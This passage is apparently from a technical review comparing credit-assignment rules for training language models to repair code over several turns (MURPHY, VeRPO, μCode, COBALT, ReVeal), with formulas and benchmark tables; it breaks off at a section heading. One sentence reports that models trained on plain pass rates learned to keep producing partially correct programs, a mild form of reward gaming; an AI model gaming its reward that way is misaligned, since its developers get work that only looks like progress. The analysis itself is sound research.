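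Every program $v$ has a score $r(v)$, the share of tests it passes. The algorithm starts with the last programs in the tree, whose credit is their own score, and works backwards. *MURPHY* compares two ways of doing this. The max reward strategy (MARS) gives a failed program the best result that it or any of its repairs achieved:

$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big).$$

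Here $C(v)$ is the set of repairs of $v$. The mean reward strategy (MERS) combines the program's own score with the average credit of its repairs:

$$\tilde r(v) = \frac{r(v) + \gamma\,\operatorname{mean}_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)}{Z(v)}.$$

The divisor $Z(v)$ keeps credits at different depths comparable. For a failed first attempt in a two-turn tree it is 2.

Take a small invented tree with two first attempts and two repairs of each:

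| First attempt | Own score | Scores of its repairs | MARS | MERS, discount 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Under MARS, B gets 1.0 because one of its repairs is fully correct. Under MERS it gets the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which is less than A gets.

The algorithm then normalizes the credits within each group of programs that answer the same prompt. A and B form one group. Because it has only two members, the program with the higher credit gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between them. MARS therefore makes B more likely and A less likely, while MERS does the reverse. A's repairs form a second group, and since their credits tie, the model learns nothing from them. B's repairs form a third, where the correct program gets +1 and the other −1. The two rules give the repairs the same advantages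 because neither rule changes the score of a program at the end of the tree.

GRPO-MT and Kevin compare attempts that had different prompts, so a repair can look good simply because it started from an easier failure. *MURPHY* avoids this by comparing each repair only with other repairs of the same program.

MARS relies heavily on branching and grouping. In the invented three-turn episode, where each failure has one repair, its maximum rule gives the turns 1, 1 and 1, the same as GRPO-MT. The rule can separate a useful failure from a useless one only by comparing it with other failures, each with its own repairs.

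Which rule is right about B depends on whether the correct repair was lucky, and two samples can't show whether it was. Taking the maximum over eight repairs makes a lucky success even more likely to count. If each repair has an independent 10% chance of being correct, at least one of eight is correct 57% of the time. This rises to 98% if each has a 40% chance, and to practically 100% if each has a 90% chance. MARS therefore distinguishes a failure the model can't fix from one it can sometimes fix, but it barely distinguishes a failure the model can fix 40% of the time from one it can fix 90% of the time.

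*MURPHY* defends the maximum by arguing that one correct repair is enough to solve a problem and that an average can obscure a rare success. This argument is good if a user can sample many repairs and recognize the correct one, but weaker if the model writes one repair at a time, as it does in *MURPHY*'s evaluation. The evaluation gives the model up to three attempts, with feedback from the visible tests, and scores its final program on the hidden tests.

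MARS nevertheless did better in those experiments. With OLMo-2-7B, a relatively weak open model, it solved 52.2% of HumanEval problems within three attempts, compared with 41.9% for MERS. On MBPP, the scores were 39.7% and 34.4%. With the stronger Qwen3-1.7B, MARS led by only about one point on each benchmark, no more than the variation between runs. Lowering the discount in MERS to 0.9 slightly reduced its scores after three attempts.

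Better repair explains only part of the gap for OLMo. On MBPP, MARS's lead grew from 1.5 points on the first attempt to 5.3 after three, which fits the idea that MARS improves repair. But on HumanEval, MARS was already 8.1 points ahead on the first attempt, before any feedback. This suggests that the choice of rule also affects how well a model learns to write its initial program.

MERS has a flaw that can't show up in two-turn experiments. Its divisor grows with the number of turns left, so it is 3 for a failed first attempt in a three-turn tree. If that attempt scores 0.9 and all its repairs are correct, it gets (0.9 + 1)/3, or about 0.63, which is less than its own score.

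### Pruning the tree

A third turn with eight repairs per failure could add as many as 512 programs for each problem. *MURPHY* limits the computation needed for training by discarding part of the tree after all the programs have been scored but before credit is passed back to earlier attempts. It tests two pruning rules. Intra-group pruning keeps the programs in each group that contribute most to the variation in scores. Inter-group pruning keeps whole groups of repairs, choosing those with the most variation. Removing a group in which every repair gets the same score seems harmless, because its advantages are all zero.

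On Qwen3-1.7B, inter-group pruning kept 40 of the 72 programs and lowered scores after three attempts by 0.4 points on HumanEval and 0.8 on MBPP. Intra-group pruning kept 36 and lowered the same scores by 2.3 and 2.1 points, although it improved first-attempt scores on both benchmarks. Losing contrast between repairs of the same program therefore seems to hurt multi-turn performance more than losing whole groups, but several of these differences are close to the variation between runs.

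Inter-group pruning cut the time spent updating the model by 74%, but it cut the time for a whole training step by only 21%, from 72.7 to 57.2 seconds, because the system still has to write and test every program before it can decide which ones to discard.

As defined, inter-group pruning can also deny credit to the most useful failures, those whose feedback led to a correct repair every time. If all eight repairs of a failed program are correct, their scores don't vary, and the rule would discard them early. The failed program then has no repairs left to draw credit from and keeps only its own score.

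Pruning reduced the computation needed to train over three turns. But for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, adding a second round of repair brought no clear gain, even though the method is designed to pass credit back through the tree. Without pruning, the model solved 83.9% of HumanEval problems after three-turn training and 86.6% after two-turn training. On MBPP, the scores were 62.2% and 62.0%. Pruning changed the three-turn scores by about a point or less.

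### Deciding how much each test counts

A pass rate gives every test equal weight. *Beyond Binary* argues that this is a mistake, because most test suites contain many easy tests and few hard ones. For 53% of the problems in its dataset, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that the model's programs passed each one over 80% of the time before training. A program can therefore score highly by passing the easy tests without making progress on the hard part of the problem.

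The method in that work, VeRPO, replaces the pass rate with a weighted sum of the tests a program passes. The weight of test $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of sampled programs that pass the test and $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of tests with a similar pass rate. The constant $\alpha$, set to 2, gives harder tests more weight, and $\delta$ is a small number that keeps the division stable. The divisor stops a hundred easy tests from outweighing ten hard ones by their number alone.

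*Beyond Binary* gives an example with 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, which only 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a pass rate of 82%. Another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, for a pass rate of 50%. If harder tests get more weight but the score isn't corrected for the number of tests at each difficulty, the first program still scores higher, 13.5 to 10.9. The full formula includes that correction, and the second program then scores higher, 0.41 to 0.13.

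The correction improved the results of training. With the rest of VeRPO unchanged, training with the full weights gave a score of 40.4% on Codeforces competition problems, compared with 35.8% for plain pass rates and 35.1% for difficulty weights alone.

VeRPO combines this turn-level score with a reward for the whole episode, which is 1 if the final program passes every test and 0 otherwise. It multiplies that reward by 0.95 for each turn used, so a success on the first turn earns 0.95 and one on the third earns 0.86. The advantage of an attempt is

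$$A_t = A^{\text{episode}} + \beta A^{\text{turn}}_t, \qquad \beta = 1.$$

The first term compares the episode's reward with the average over ten episodes on the same problem. This term is the same for every attempt in the episode, as in GRPO-MT. The second term compares the attempt's own weighted score with the average over all attempts in those ten episodes.

With plain pass rates in place of the weighted scores, the attempts in the invented episode get 1.26, 1.06 and 1.86 before the algorithm subtracts the averages. The shared reward gives the attempt that crashed some credit for the eventual success, but no more than it gives the first attempt, and the crashed attempt's low score leaves it with the lowest total. *Beyond Binary* does this deliberately, arguing that every attempt is a complete program that faces the full test suite, so its score already measures its quality and credit needn't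 be traced between turns. But that score doesn't measure how useful the program's error message is, and in the invented episode the worst program produced the most useful message.

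## Can each attempt be rewarded without regard to later turns?

VeRPO scores each attempt separately but also adds a reward for the whole episode. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (ICML 2025), Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that training can ignore the rest of the episode, because the model can write a correct program on the next turn whatever it wrote before. They call a task with this property *one-step recoverable*. Their method, μCode, trains a model to write the best program it can at every turn, with no credit for a failure that leads to a later success. If they are right, the previous section's rules for passing credit backwards are unnecessary.

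### What a wrong program costs

The formal version measures each program against the best possible choice. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy earns from history $s$ onward, and let $Q^*(s,y)$ be the return if the next program is $y$ and every later choice is optimal. Their difference, $A^*(s,y) = Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s)$, is the advantage of $y$ under the optimal policy. Jain and colleagues define a task as one-step recoverable if

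$$A^*(s,y) \le 1 \quad \text{for every history } s \text{ and program } y.$$

In their set-up a program scores 1 if it passes all the public and hidden tests and 0 otherwise. This score, $R(x,y)$, depends on the problem $x$ and the program $y$, but not on earlier attempts. An optimal policy can therefore disregard the history and write a correct program immediately. They set $Q^*(s,y)$ equal to $R(x,y)$, which gives

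$$A^*(s,y) = R(x,y) - \max_{y'} R(x,y').$$

If the problem has a solution, a correct program has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one has −1. In the invented episode, where the attempts scored 40%, 20% and 100%, the first two programs both get −1, even though the crash made the third program possible.

Jain and colleagues conclude that imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce an expert's choices, can replace reinforcement learning for code repair. The expert only has to recognize a correct program, whereas in most tasks it would have to know how each choice affects later ones.

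### How μCode trains a model

The model, called the generator, first works through the training problems in episodes of up to three turns. The system stores every history and every program, then trains a second model, the verifier, to score programs, using the test results as the correct labels. The verifier sees the problem and one program but none of the earlier attempts.

For each problem the verifier scores all the programs collected so far, a set written $\mathcal{D}(x)$, and the system picks the one with the highest score:

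$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{D}(x)} R_\phi(x,y).$$

The system then relabels every stored history for that problem, replacing the generator's own response with $y^*$ as the target. It fine-tunes the generator to reproduce these targets and repeats the cycle with new episodes.

Suppose the verifier ranks the third program highest in the invented episode. The generator then learns to write that program from the problem alone, from the problem with the first failure, and from the problem with both failures. The program that crashed appears in one of the prompts but is never a target.

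The experiments used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and the 374 training problems in MBPP. Training ran for two cycles, and the generator restarted from the original Llama weights in each. The verifier started from the same Llama model as the generator. It chose better programs when it was trained to rank a correct program above an incorrect one than when it was trained to predict whether a single program was correct.

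μCode also uses the verifier after training. At each turn the generator writes five programs, and the system picks one to continue with. Jain and colleagues tried several ways of picking, with these results for the 1B model:

| How the system picks one of five programs | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.9 | 31.5 |
| Highest verifier score | 45.1 | 35.4 |
| Any program that passes the public tests | 49.8 | 39.0 |
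| Public tests, then verifier score | 50.7 | 41.7 |

The verifier is clearly better than chance, but it adds only one to three points once the system can run all five programs on the public tests. These scores also require up to 15 programs per problem, five times as many as an ordinary three-turn episode.

### A bound that grows linearly with the number of turns

The theoretical result for μCode compares the total reward $J$ of the expert, $\pi^*$, with that of the trained model, $\pi$. After $N$ cycles of training, at least one of the resulting models satisfies

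$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(T\,(\epsilon + \kappa_N)\big),$$

where $T$ is the number of turns. The first error term, $\epsilon$, is the smallest imitation error that a model of this kind can achieve. The second, $\kappa_N$, is the average regret, the extra error that remains because training has run for only $N$ cycles.

The proof expresses the gap between the two policies as a sum of advantages, one for each turn. If no mistake can lower the reward by more than 1, the sum is at most the number of turns times the imitation error. The proof then uses an established result on imitation learning, that a learner that collects its own histories and has an expert label them will eventually come close to the smallest achievable error.

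Jain and colleagues contrast this with tasks where the worst-case loss grows with the square of $T$. Suppose a model makes a new mistake on 5% of turns. If each mistake loses one turn's reward, the expected loss over eight turns is 0.4. If each mistake loses the reward for that turn and all later ones, the expected loss can reach 0.05 × (8 + 7 + … + 1) = 1.8. μCode's episodes last three turns, for which the losses are 0.15 and 0.30, so a linear bound is only modestly better at this length.

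The bound is also loose for programs. It measures how much probability the model puts on the expert's exact choice, so a different correct program counts as an error. If a target has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 99%, it writes that exact program only 37% of the time, and the imitation error by the proof's measure is about 1.27. Over three turns the bound is then about 3.8, although an episode in μCode can't lose more than 1.

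The bound also compares the model with an expert that may be wrong. μCode's expert can only choose among programs the generator has written. If none of them solves the problem, the system trains the generator to answer every history with a wrong program.

### Why did the learned verifier beat the tests?

The verifier is an imperfect substitute for the tests, so relabelling with programs that passed them ought to work at least as well. Jain and colleagues checked this with the 1B model by comparing three versions of relabelling. In the first, which they call oracle relabelling, the target was a program that had passed every test. In the second, the verifier chose the target. The third combined the training examples from the first two.

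Oracle relabelling did worst. Relabelling with the verifier's choices gave the best results on MBPP and was about level with the combined set on HumanEval. The μCode paper takes this as evidence that the method's gains come from the learned verifier.

The theory does not predict this. The optimal policy in the proof writes a program that passes all the tests, and the oracle supplies such a program, so any benefit from the verifier must come from something the theorem leaves out. The verifier may also rank the correct programs against each other and so pick targets that are easier to learn from. It can also supply a target for problems that the generator never solved, where a nearly correct program may be better than no example. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it used only the smaller model.

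### COBALT: one new program for each history

*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) applied the same idea with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its method, COBALT, treats each turn as a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem where the learner sees a situation, acts once and gets a reward, and the action doesn't affect which situation comes next.

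A reference model first writes 16 episodes of up to three turns for each problem. After each program, it receives one failing public test. The system keeps up to four episodes per problem, favoring those with the most varied scores, and cuts them by turn into partial histories. These might contain the problem, a first program and its feedback, or two programs and the feedback on both. In training, the model starts from one of these stored histories, writes a single new program, and receives a reward for that program alone.

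For each history, the model writes 16 programs, and GRPO compares them with each other. As in *MURPHY*, all the programs in a group answer the same prompt. But a program's reward is not passed back to the attempt before it, because the reference model wrote that attempt before training began.

Training this way takes less compute because the model never has to write a whole episode. The experiments ran on four GPUs, compared with 288 for RLEF's 8B models. They used R1-Distill 8B and Qwen3 8B, both trained to reason before answering, and problems from TACO, a set of programming competition tasks. Chen and colleagues made each reference model by training one of these base models with some single-turn reinforcement learning. They also trained the base models directly on the reference models' histories, which worked about as well on a separate benchmark.

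In the theory, the reward is the share of hidden tests the program passes. Training instead used a stepped reward of 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for at least half, 0 for some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for none. In early experiments, models trained on the plain pass rate learned to keep producing partially correct programs. The reward also includes a tenth of the change in pass rate from the best earlier program in the history, along with terms for formatting and reasoning length.

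### What COBALT's objective leaves out

Chen and colleagues compare two objectives. The first, $J$, is the average score per turn that a model can expect when it writes the whole episode itself:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{R(s_1,y_1) + \cdots + R(s_T,y_T)}{T}\right].$$

Here $R(s_t,y_t)$ is the pass rate of the program written at turn $t$. The second objective, $J_{\text{step}}$, averages the scores in the same way, but the reference model supplies the history at every turn. A first program can raise $J$ by making the second one easier, but it can't raise $J_{\text{step}}$ this way, because the trained model's first program never appears in a later history.

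Even $J$ doesn't measure final success, since it averages the scores over all the turns. The invented episode averages 53%. An episode whose three programs each pass 60% of the tests averages 60%, so $J$ ranks it higher even though it never solves the problem. RLEF's reward would be +1 for the first episode and −1 for the second. COBALT's stepped reward also ranks them correctly, with averages of 0.33 for the first and 0.2 for the second, leaving aside the smaller terms.

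COBALT's theorem limits the difference between optimizing $J$ and optimizing $J_{\text{step}}$. Let $\pi_1^*$ be the best policy for $J$ and $\pi_2^*$ the best for $J_{\text{step}}$, and suppose that no policy may have a KL divergence from the reference model greater than $\eta$, whatever the history. Then

$$J(\pi_1^*) - J(\pi_2^*) \le 2\sqrt{2}\,(T+1)\sqrt{\eta}.$$

The reasoning is that a model close to the reference scores almost the same as the reference under either objective. Since the two objectives agree exactly on the reference model, they can't differ much on any model close to it.

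Chen and colleagues note that this proof doesn't use one-step recoverability. The bound holds in any task with bounded rewards, including one where an early mistake can't be corrected. They describe the bound as linear in $T$, compared with the usual quadratic bound for training on stored data. But $J$ is an average over turns, while quadratic bounds are normally for the total. Multiplying both sides by $T$ to get the total makes this bound quadratic too.

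A more serious weakness is that the guarantee for training with COBALT is looser than the one for leaving the reference model untrained. An intermediate step in the same proof shows that every permitted policy, including the best one, scores within $\sqrt{2}\,T\sqrt{\eta}$ of the reference model. The measured KL loss stayed below 0.0005 in training. With that value for $\eta$ and three turns, the theorem allows COBALT's best policy to fall 25 percentage points short of the optimum, while the untrained reference model can fall short by at most 9.5 points. The theorem limits the harm from choosing the simpler objective but gives no reason to expect it to improve the model.

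### Does the formal condition exclude anything?

μCode's definition requires $A^*$ never to exceed 1. But $V^*$ is by definition the highest return available from a history, so no program can do better and $A^*$ can never be positive. Every task therefore meets the condition. The proof actually relies on the absolute size of $A^*$, which needs a lower limit as well. COBALT's restatement supplies one:

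$$-1 \le A^*(s,y) \le 0.$$

The lower limit is a real restriction if every turn earns its own score, as in $J$. It means that a bad first program loses at most one turn's score and leaves the remaining turns as promising as before. This holds for an optimal policy writing code, but it would not hold for a task where one mistake prevents success on every later turn.

The inequality imposes no restriction if an episode earns at most 1 in total, because no mistake can then reduce the total reward by more than 1. Chess scored as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else would meet the condition, even though a blunder on the tenth move can lose the game. μCode's episodes also earn at most 1, since they stop at the first program that passes the public tests. The intuitive claim that a correct program is always one turn away distinguishes programming from chess, but the inequality does so only if each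 turn has its own reward.

### An optimal policy has nothing to learn from feedback

A deeper problem is that the optimal policy in the argument writes a correct program on the next turn for any solvable problem, whatever the history contains. It would therefore do as well without the error messages.

In the RLEF example, the crash raised the predicted chance of success from 20% to 60%, but for the optimal policy the chance was 100% both before and after the crash. Taken literally, the argument would therefore also imply that execution feedback is useless.

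A number-guessing game has the same structure. A player has seven guesses at a number from 1 to 100 and learns after each one whether the number is higher or lower. A player who already knew the number could win on any guess, including the first. For anyone else, every opening guess has the same 1% chance of being right, so a rule that maximizes the immediate chance of success ranks 50 and 1 equally. But a player who keeps halving the range always succeeds within seven guesses, while one who counts up from 1 succeeds 7% of the time.

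The immediate score can also favor the worse choice. Suppose a model has two turns left and can write either of two programs. The first has a 30% chance of being correct, but if it fails, the feedback reveals nothing, and the next attempt also has a 30% chance. The second has only a 20% chance, but if it fails, the feedback identifies the faulty case and raises the next attempt's chance to 80%. The model solves the problem 51% of the time if it starts with the first program and 84% of the time if it starts with the second. A model trained to maximize each program's own score will write the first.

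Real models lack two kinds of information, the first of which is information missing from the prompt. Hidden tests help determine the reward, and where the problem statement is ambiguous, the model can't know which reading they require. In reinforcement learning terms, the task is partially observed. For COBALT's evaluation on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, Chen and colleagues withheld more information by removing the public tests and their explanations from the problem statements. The first failing test therefore gives the model information it could not have read there.

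In other cases the prompt contains everything the model needs, but the model can't work out the consequences. In the RLEF episode about remainders, the model could in principle have calculated that trying every divisor would take too long, but it changed its approach only after a timeout.

### One target for every history

μCode's relabelling builds the same assumption into the training data. All the histories of a problem receive the same target program, whatever the feedback said. Suppose one failed attempt is a single line away from being correct and another uses a hopeless algorithm. If the target uses a third approach, the first example teaches the model to throw away a nearly finished program. The error message had identified the line to change, but the target doesn't depend on it.

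By contrast, when Gehring and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, they kept each target with the failures that had preceded it, so the target could be a response to the feedback.

A model trained on a shared target may still learn to use the history. If the failed program resembles the target, copying the program's correct parts makes the target easier to predict, and the error message may show which parts to change. But the data don't guarantee that either will help, and a model that has memorized the answers to 374 training problems can predict those answers without using the history.

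COBALT avoids this problem because the model writes new programs for each history and the tests score each one. If a message makes a correct program easier to write, using that message increases the reward. COBALT can therefore teach a model to respond to a failure, but it does not reward the model for writing programs whose failures would be informative.

### How far the defense goes

The best defense of rewarding each attempt on its own is the narrower claim that a failed program uses up a turn but doesn't change the problem. An agent that deletes a file, by contrast, may not be able to get it back. Chen and colleagues offer the intuition that a poor action does limited harm to later steps, and they leave tasks where mistakes are harder to undo to future work. On this reading, single-turn training can fail to account only for the information an attempt provides.

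That loss may be small if the best program is usually also the most informative. Jain and colleagues suggest that the verifier helps even when all five candidates are wrong because a better wrong program may produce more relevant feedback. This is plausible because an error message about a nearly correct program often points to the last remaining fault. If so, the choice of program affects later turns, which the formal argument leaves out. The best program can also be less informative than another, as it is in the invented episode.

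COBALT answers the objection that real models don't already know the solution by filtering its data. During data collection, Chen and colleagues discard every episode in which the reference model never wrote a correct program, so the model has solved each remaining problem at least once. They explain this filter as a way to narrow the gap between the optimal policy in the definition and what an actual model can do.

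The filter is weaker than the definition, which requires a correct program to be reachable in one turn from every history. An episode passes the filter if any of its programs is correct. COBALT's episodes can continue after a success, so an episode also passes if its first program is correct and a later turn breaks it. A single success doesn't show how often the model would recover from a particular failure, and the filter provides no evidence about new problems after training.

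The results by turn are stronger evidence. The table shows how many percentage points COBALT added to the share of problems solved by the reference model it started from. TACO-Dev is a set of 250 TACO problems kept out of training.

| Model and benchmark | First program | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, TACO-Dev | +4.5 | +8.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B, LiveCodeBench | +2.2 | +3.5 |
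| Qwen3 8B, TACO-Dev | +3.3 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, LiveCodeBench | +1.0 | +3.3 |

In all four cases the gain was larger after the revisions than on the first program, although the training histories came from episodes of at most three turns. Rewarding one program at a time can evidently improve performance over many turns. The trained models also followed false test results more readily than the base models did, so they were not ignoring their history.

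These gains don't show whether giving credit for informative failures would improve results further. Testing that would require training the same model from the same histories, letting some of its new programs continue to another turn, and giving those programs credit for what followed. Both papers compare their methods with multi-turn alternatives, but those alternatives differ in other ways besides how they assign credit.

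## Do turn-level credit rules beat a single end-of-episode reward?

In the published comparisons, models trained with turn-level credit usually score higher than models trained with a single reward at the end. The credit rule's share of that difference is much less certain, because most of the comparisons also change something else, such as which programs the algorithm compares with each other, the prompt format at test time, or the training problems.

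A clean test would train the same model twice on the same problems, with equal numbers of programs and updates, and change only the credit rule. It would test both versions in the same format and repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance. None of the comparisons below does all of this.

### One model with and without turn-level rewards

Jin and colleagues come closest, with an experiment on ReVeal, the method in which the model writes its own tests. They trained two versions of DAPO-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on TACO problems, with up to three turns per problem. One version received only the reward for the final program, and the other also received the turn-level rewards. Both had eight turns at test time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

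| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Final program only | 36.1 | 27.4 |
| Final program and turn-level rewards | 37.7 | 30.4 |

The turn-level rewards added 1.6 and 3.0 points. With the final reward alone, revision broke 1.3% of the initially correct programs on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests, but with turn-level rewards it broke none.

Single-turn training from the same starting model reached 32.8% and 21.0%. Training over several turns with only a final reward therefore improved results more than the turn-level rewards did, although part of the gain comes from having eight turns instead of one at test time.

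The experiment doesn't show that rewarding each program helps, because ReVeal's turn-level rewards also score the tests that the model writes. Better tests alone could stop the model from "fixing" a correct program, and Jin and colleagues give much the same explanation for why correct programs were spoiled. They report no spread for the scores, so a difference of 1.6 points is also hard to interpret.

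### MURPHY against GRPO-MT

*MURPHY* has the most extensive comparison with an end-of-episode reward. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic set of programming exercises. Their baseline was GRPO-MT, which gives the same credit to everything the model wrote in an episode. MURPHY and the baseline both trained over two turns. The researchers also trained the models with μCode, using its recommended settings.

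At test time, every model had up to three turns in the Reflexion format, in which it reflects on a failure before trying again. These are the percentages of problems solved, with the standard deviation over three runs. The MURPHY column uses MARS, the rule that gives a failed attempt the reward of its best repair.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO-MT | μCode | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
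| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 0.9 | 41.5 ± 1.1 | 52.2 ± 2.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 29.6 ± 0.3 | 33.6 ± 0.7 | 31.6 ± 0.6 | 39.7 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 80.1 ± 1.3 | 82.1 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 53.9 ± 3.5 | 58.5 ± 1.0 | 56.2 ± 0.6 | 62.0 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 93.8 ± 1.0 | 94.1 ± 1.5 | 95.7 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 70.9 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 73.3 ± 1.3 |

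MURPHY scored highest in every row. Its largest lead over the next-best score was 6.2 points, for OLMo on HumanEval, where the next-best score was the untrained model's. GRPO-MT and μCode both made OLMo worse on that benchmark, which left GRPO-MT 10.4 points behind MURPHY. Beating a baseline that made the model worse is not a demanding test, though. GRPO-MT and MURPHY used the same learning rate and KL penalty, which may have suited MURPHY better.

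On MBPP, where GRPO-MT did improve OLMo, MURPHY led it by 6.1 points. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was only 1.9 points on either benchmark.

The spread in the table probably understates the uncertainty, since it seems to come from testing one trained model three times. In another experiment, the researchers tested what they describe as the same GRPO-MT version of Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval, again in the Reflexion format, and it scored 81.1% instead of 82.1%. Retraining the model from scratch could change the score by more than that.

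The leads were larger on harder problems. Given up to five turns on LiveCodeBench-v6, Qwen3-4B trained with MURPHY solved 67.6% of the medium problems and 24.3% of the hard ones. With GRPO-MT, which uses a single end-of-episode reward, it solved 60.6% and 19.1%, no better than the untrained model. MURPHY therefore led the end-of-episode reward by 7.0 and 5.2 points. The gains the researchers highlight, 4.38 and 4.20 points, are over μCode, which came second.

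The result also held in other set-ups with Qwen3-1.7B. MURPHY outscored GRPO-MT at every training-set size tested from 1,000 to 4,000 problems, by an average of 3.9 points on HumanEval and 5.1 on MBPP. A pruned version of MURPHY also kept its lead on HumanEval under two other ways of organizing the attempts.

### Where does MURPHY's lead come from?

MURPHY beat GRPO-MT while writing fewer programs in training. For each problem, GRPO-MT wrote 72 first programs and then one repair of every failure. MURPHY's tree started from eight first programs and had at most 72 programs in total. If half the first programs fail, GRPO-MT writes 108 programs and MURPHY writes 40. Almost all of GRPO-MT's extra programs are first attempts, since the number of repairs is similar (36 and 32).

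But MURPHY, unlike GRPO-MT, also compares each repair only with other repairs of the same failed program. This could improve a model's repairs even if the failed program received no credit for them.

The results for MERS, MURPHY's averaging rule, help a little here because MERS uses the same tree and groups as MARS. The table compares scores after three turns.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO-MT | MERS | MARS |
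|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 41.9 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 33.6 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 82.1 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.0 |

With OLMo, the tree and the averaging rule together were hardly better than GRPO-MT, and switching from the average to the maximum produced nearly all of the lead over GRPO-MT. With Qwen3-1.7B, the tree and the averaging rule already produced most of the lead. So the choice of credit rule can matter a great deal, but the effect differed between the two models.

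MARS and MERS both pass credit back to earlier turns, so comparing them doesn't measure the benefit of doing so. Measuring it would require a run that keeps the tree but gives each failure only the average final score of its repairs, which is roughly what an end-of-episode reward gives over many episodes. *MURPHY* doesn't include such a run.

The first-turn scores also cast doubt on whether crediting useful failures mainly teaches a model to repair code. If it does, MURPHY's lead over GRPO-MT should grow from the first program to the third. The lead did grow for OLMo, from 6.5 to 10.4 points on HumanEval and from 1.0 to 6.1 on MBPP. With Qwen3-1.7B on MBPP, MURPHY went from 1.3 points behind to 3.5 ahead. But on HumanEval its lead shrank from 9.3 to 4.5 points with Qwen3-1.7B and from 3.5 to 1.9 with Qwen3-4B. The lead may have shrunk because there is less room to improve near the top of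 the scale, but MURPHY evidently also taught these models to write better first programs.

### μCode and ReVeal in the same experiments

μCode, which rewards each program without regard to later turns, was about level with GRPO-MT on HumanEval and MBPP. Each was ahead in three of the six rows. On LiveCodeBench, with Qwen3-4B and five turns, μCode led GRPO-MT by 1.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones.

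This comparison is weak evidence for or against single-step rewards. μCode imitates selected programs, whereas GRPO-MT uses reinforcement learning, so the credit rule is only one of several differences. Jain and colleagues also designed μCode to use its verifier to choose among several candidates at each turn, but the shared test format doesn't seem to include that step.

ReVeal appears only in the LiveCodeBench experiment, where it solved 61.6% of medium problems and 19.1% of hard ones after five turns, about the same as the untrained model. It kept its own prompt and output format, and it trained over three turns instead of two. It was also designed to use tests that the model writes itself, which may be a handicap for a 4-billion-parameter model when the others get real test results. MURPHY's lead over ReVeal is therefore weak evidence about which way of assigning credit is better.

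### COBALT and two sets of borrowed scores

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the current version of their paper, under a new title. Its abstract says their method matches two multi-turn baselines, GRPO-MT and VeRPO, but its introduction says the method outperforms both. VeRPO is the method that gives harder tests more weight. All the scores are for Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench.

| Method | First program | After three revisions |
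|---|---|---|
| GRPO-MT | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| COBALT | 26.8 ± 0.1 | 34.9 ± 0.3 |
| COBALT after single-turn training | 28.0 ± 0.4 | 34.6 ± 0.1 |

COBALT was behind on the first program but ahead after three revisions. The version trained directly from Qwen3 gained 8.1 points from revision, about twice VeRPO's gain and almost four times GRPO-MT's.

But Chen and colleagues copied both baselines' scores from *Beyond Binary* rather than running the baselines themselves. The models in that paper had trained on different problems with different settings, and Chen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the score differences as a controlled estimate. "Competitive", the word they use in their results section, is the best description. Their LiveCodeBench set has 175 problems, so if both papers used comparable sets, the 1.8-point lead over VeRPO amounts to about three problems.

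*COBALT* also contains an unexplained discrepancy in its own scores. In an appendix, the version that started from single-turn training scores 30.8% on the first program and 37.4% after three revisions, both 2.8 points higher than in the table. For the table, Chen and colleagues drew eight of their sixteen episodes per problem at random to match the number in *Beyond Binary*, but a random half shouldn't lower the average by nearly three points. The two sets of scores probably come from different problems or settings. The discrepancy is larger than COBALT's lead over VeRPO, and the table's small spreads don't include it because they measure only variation between random draws.

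The VeRPO and GRPO-MT rows are both borrowed from *Beyond Binary*, so they are more comparable with each other than with COBALT. VeRPO, which combines turn-level scores with an end-of-episode reward, scored 0.7 points higher than GRPO-MT on the first program and 2.6 points higher after three revisions.

The comparison between COBALT and its reference models is more controlled, since Chen and colleagues tested both themselves. But the reference models had been trained only on single attempts, so COBALT's gains show the value of more training with feedback in the prompt, not whether a reward for each program beats a single reward at the end. The confidence intervals for these gains also don't account for variation between training runs.

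### μCode against imitation of successful episodes

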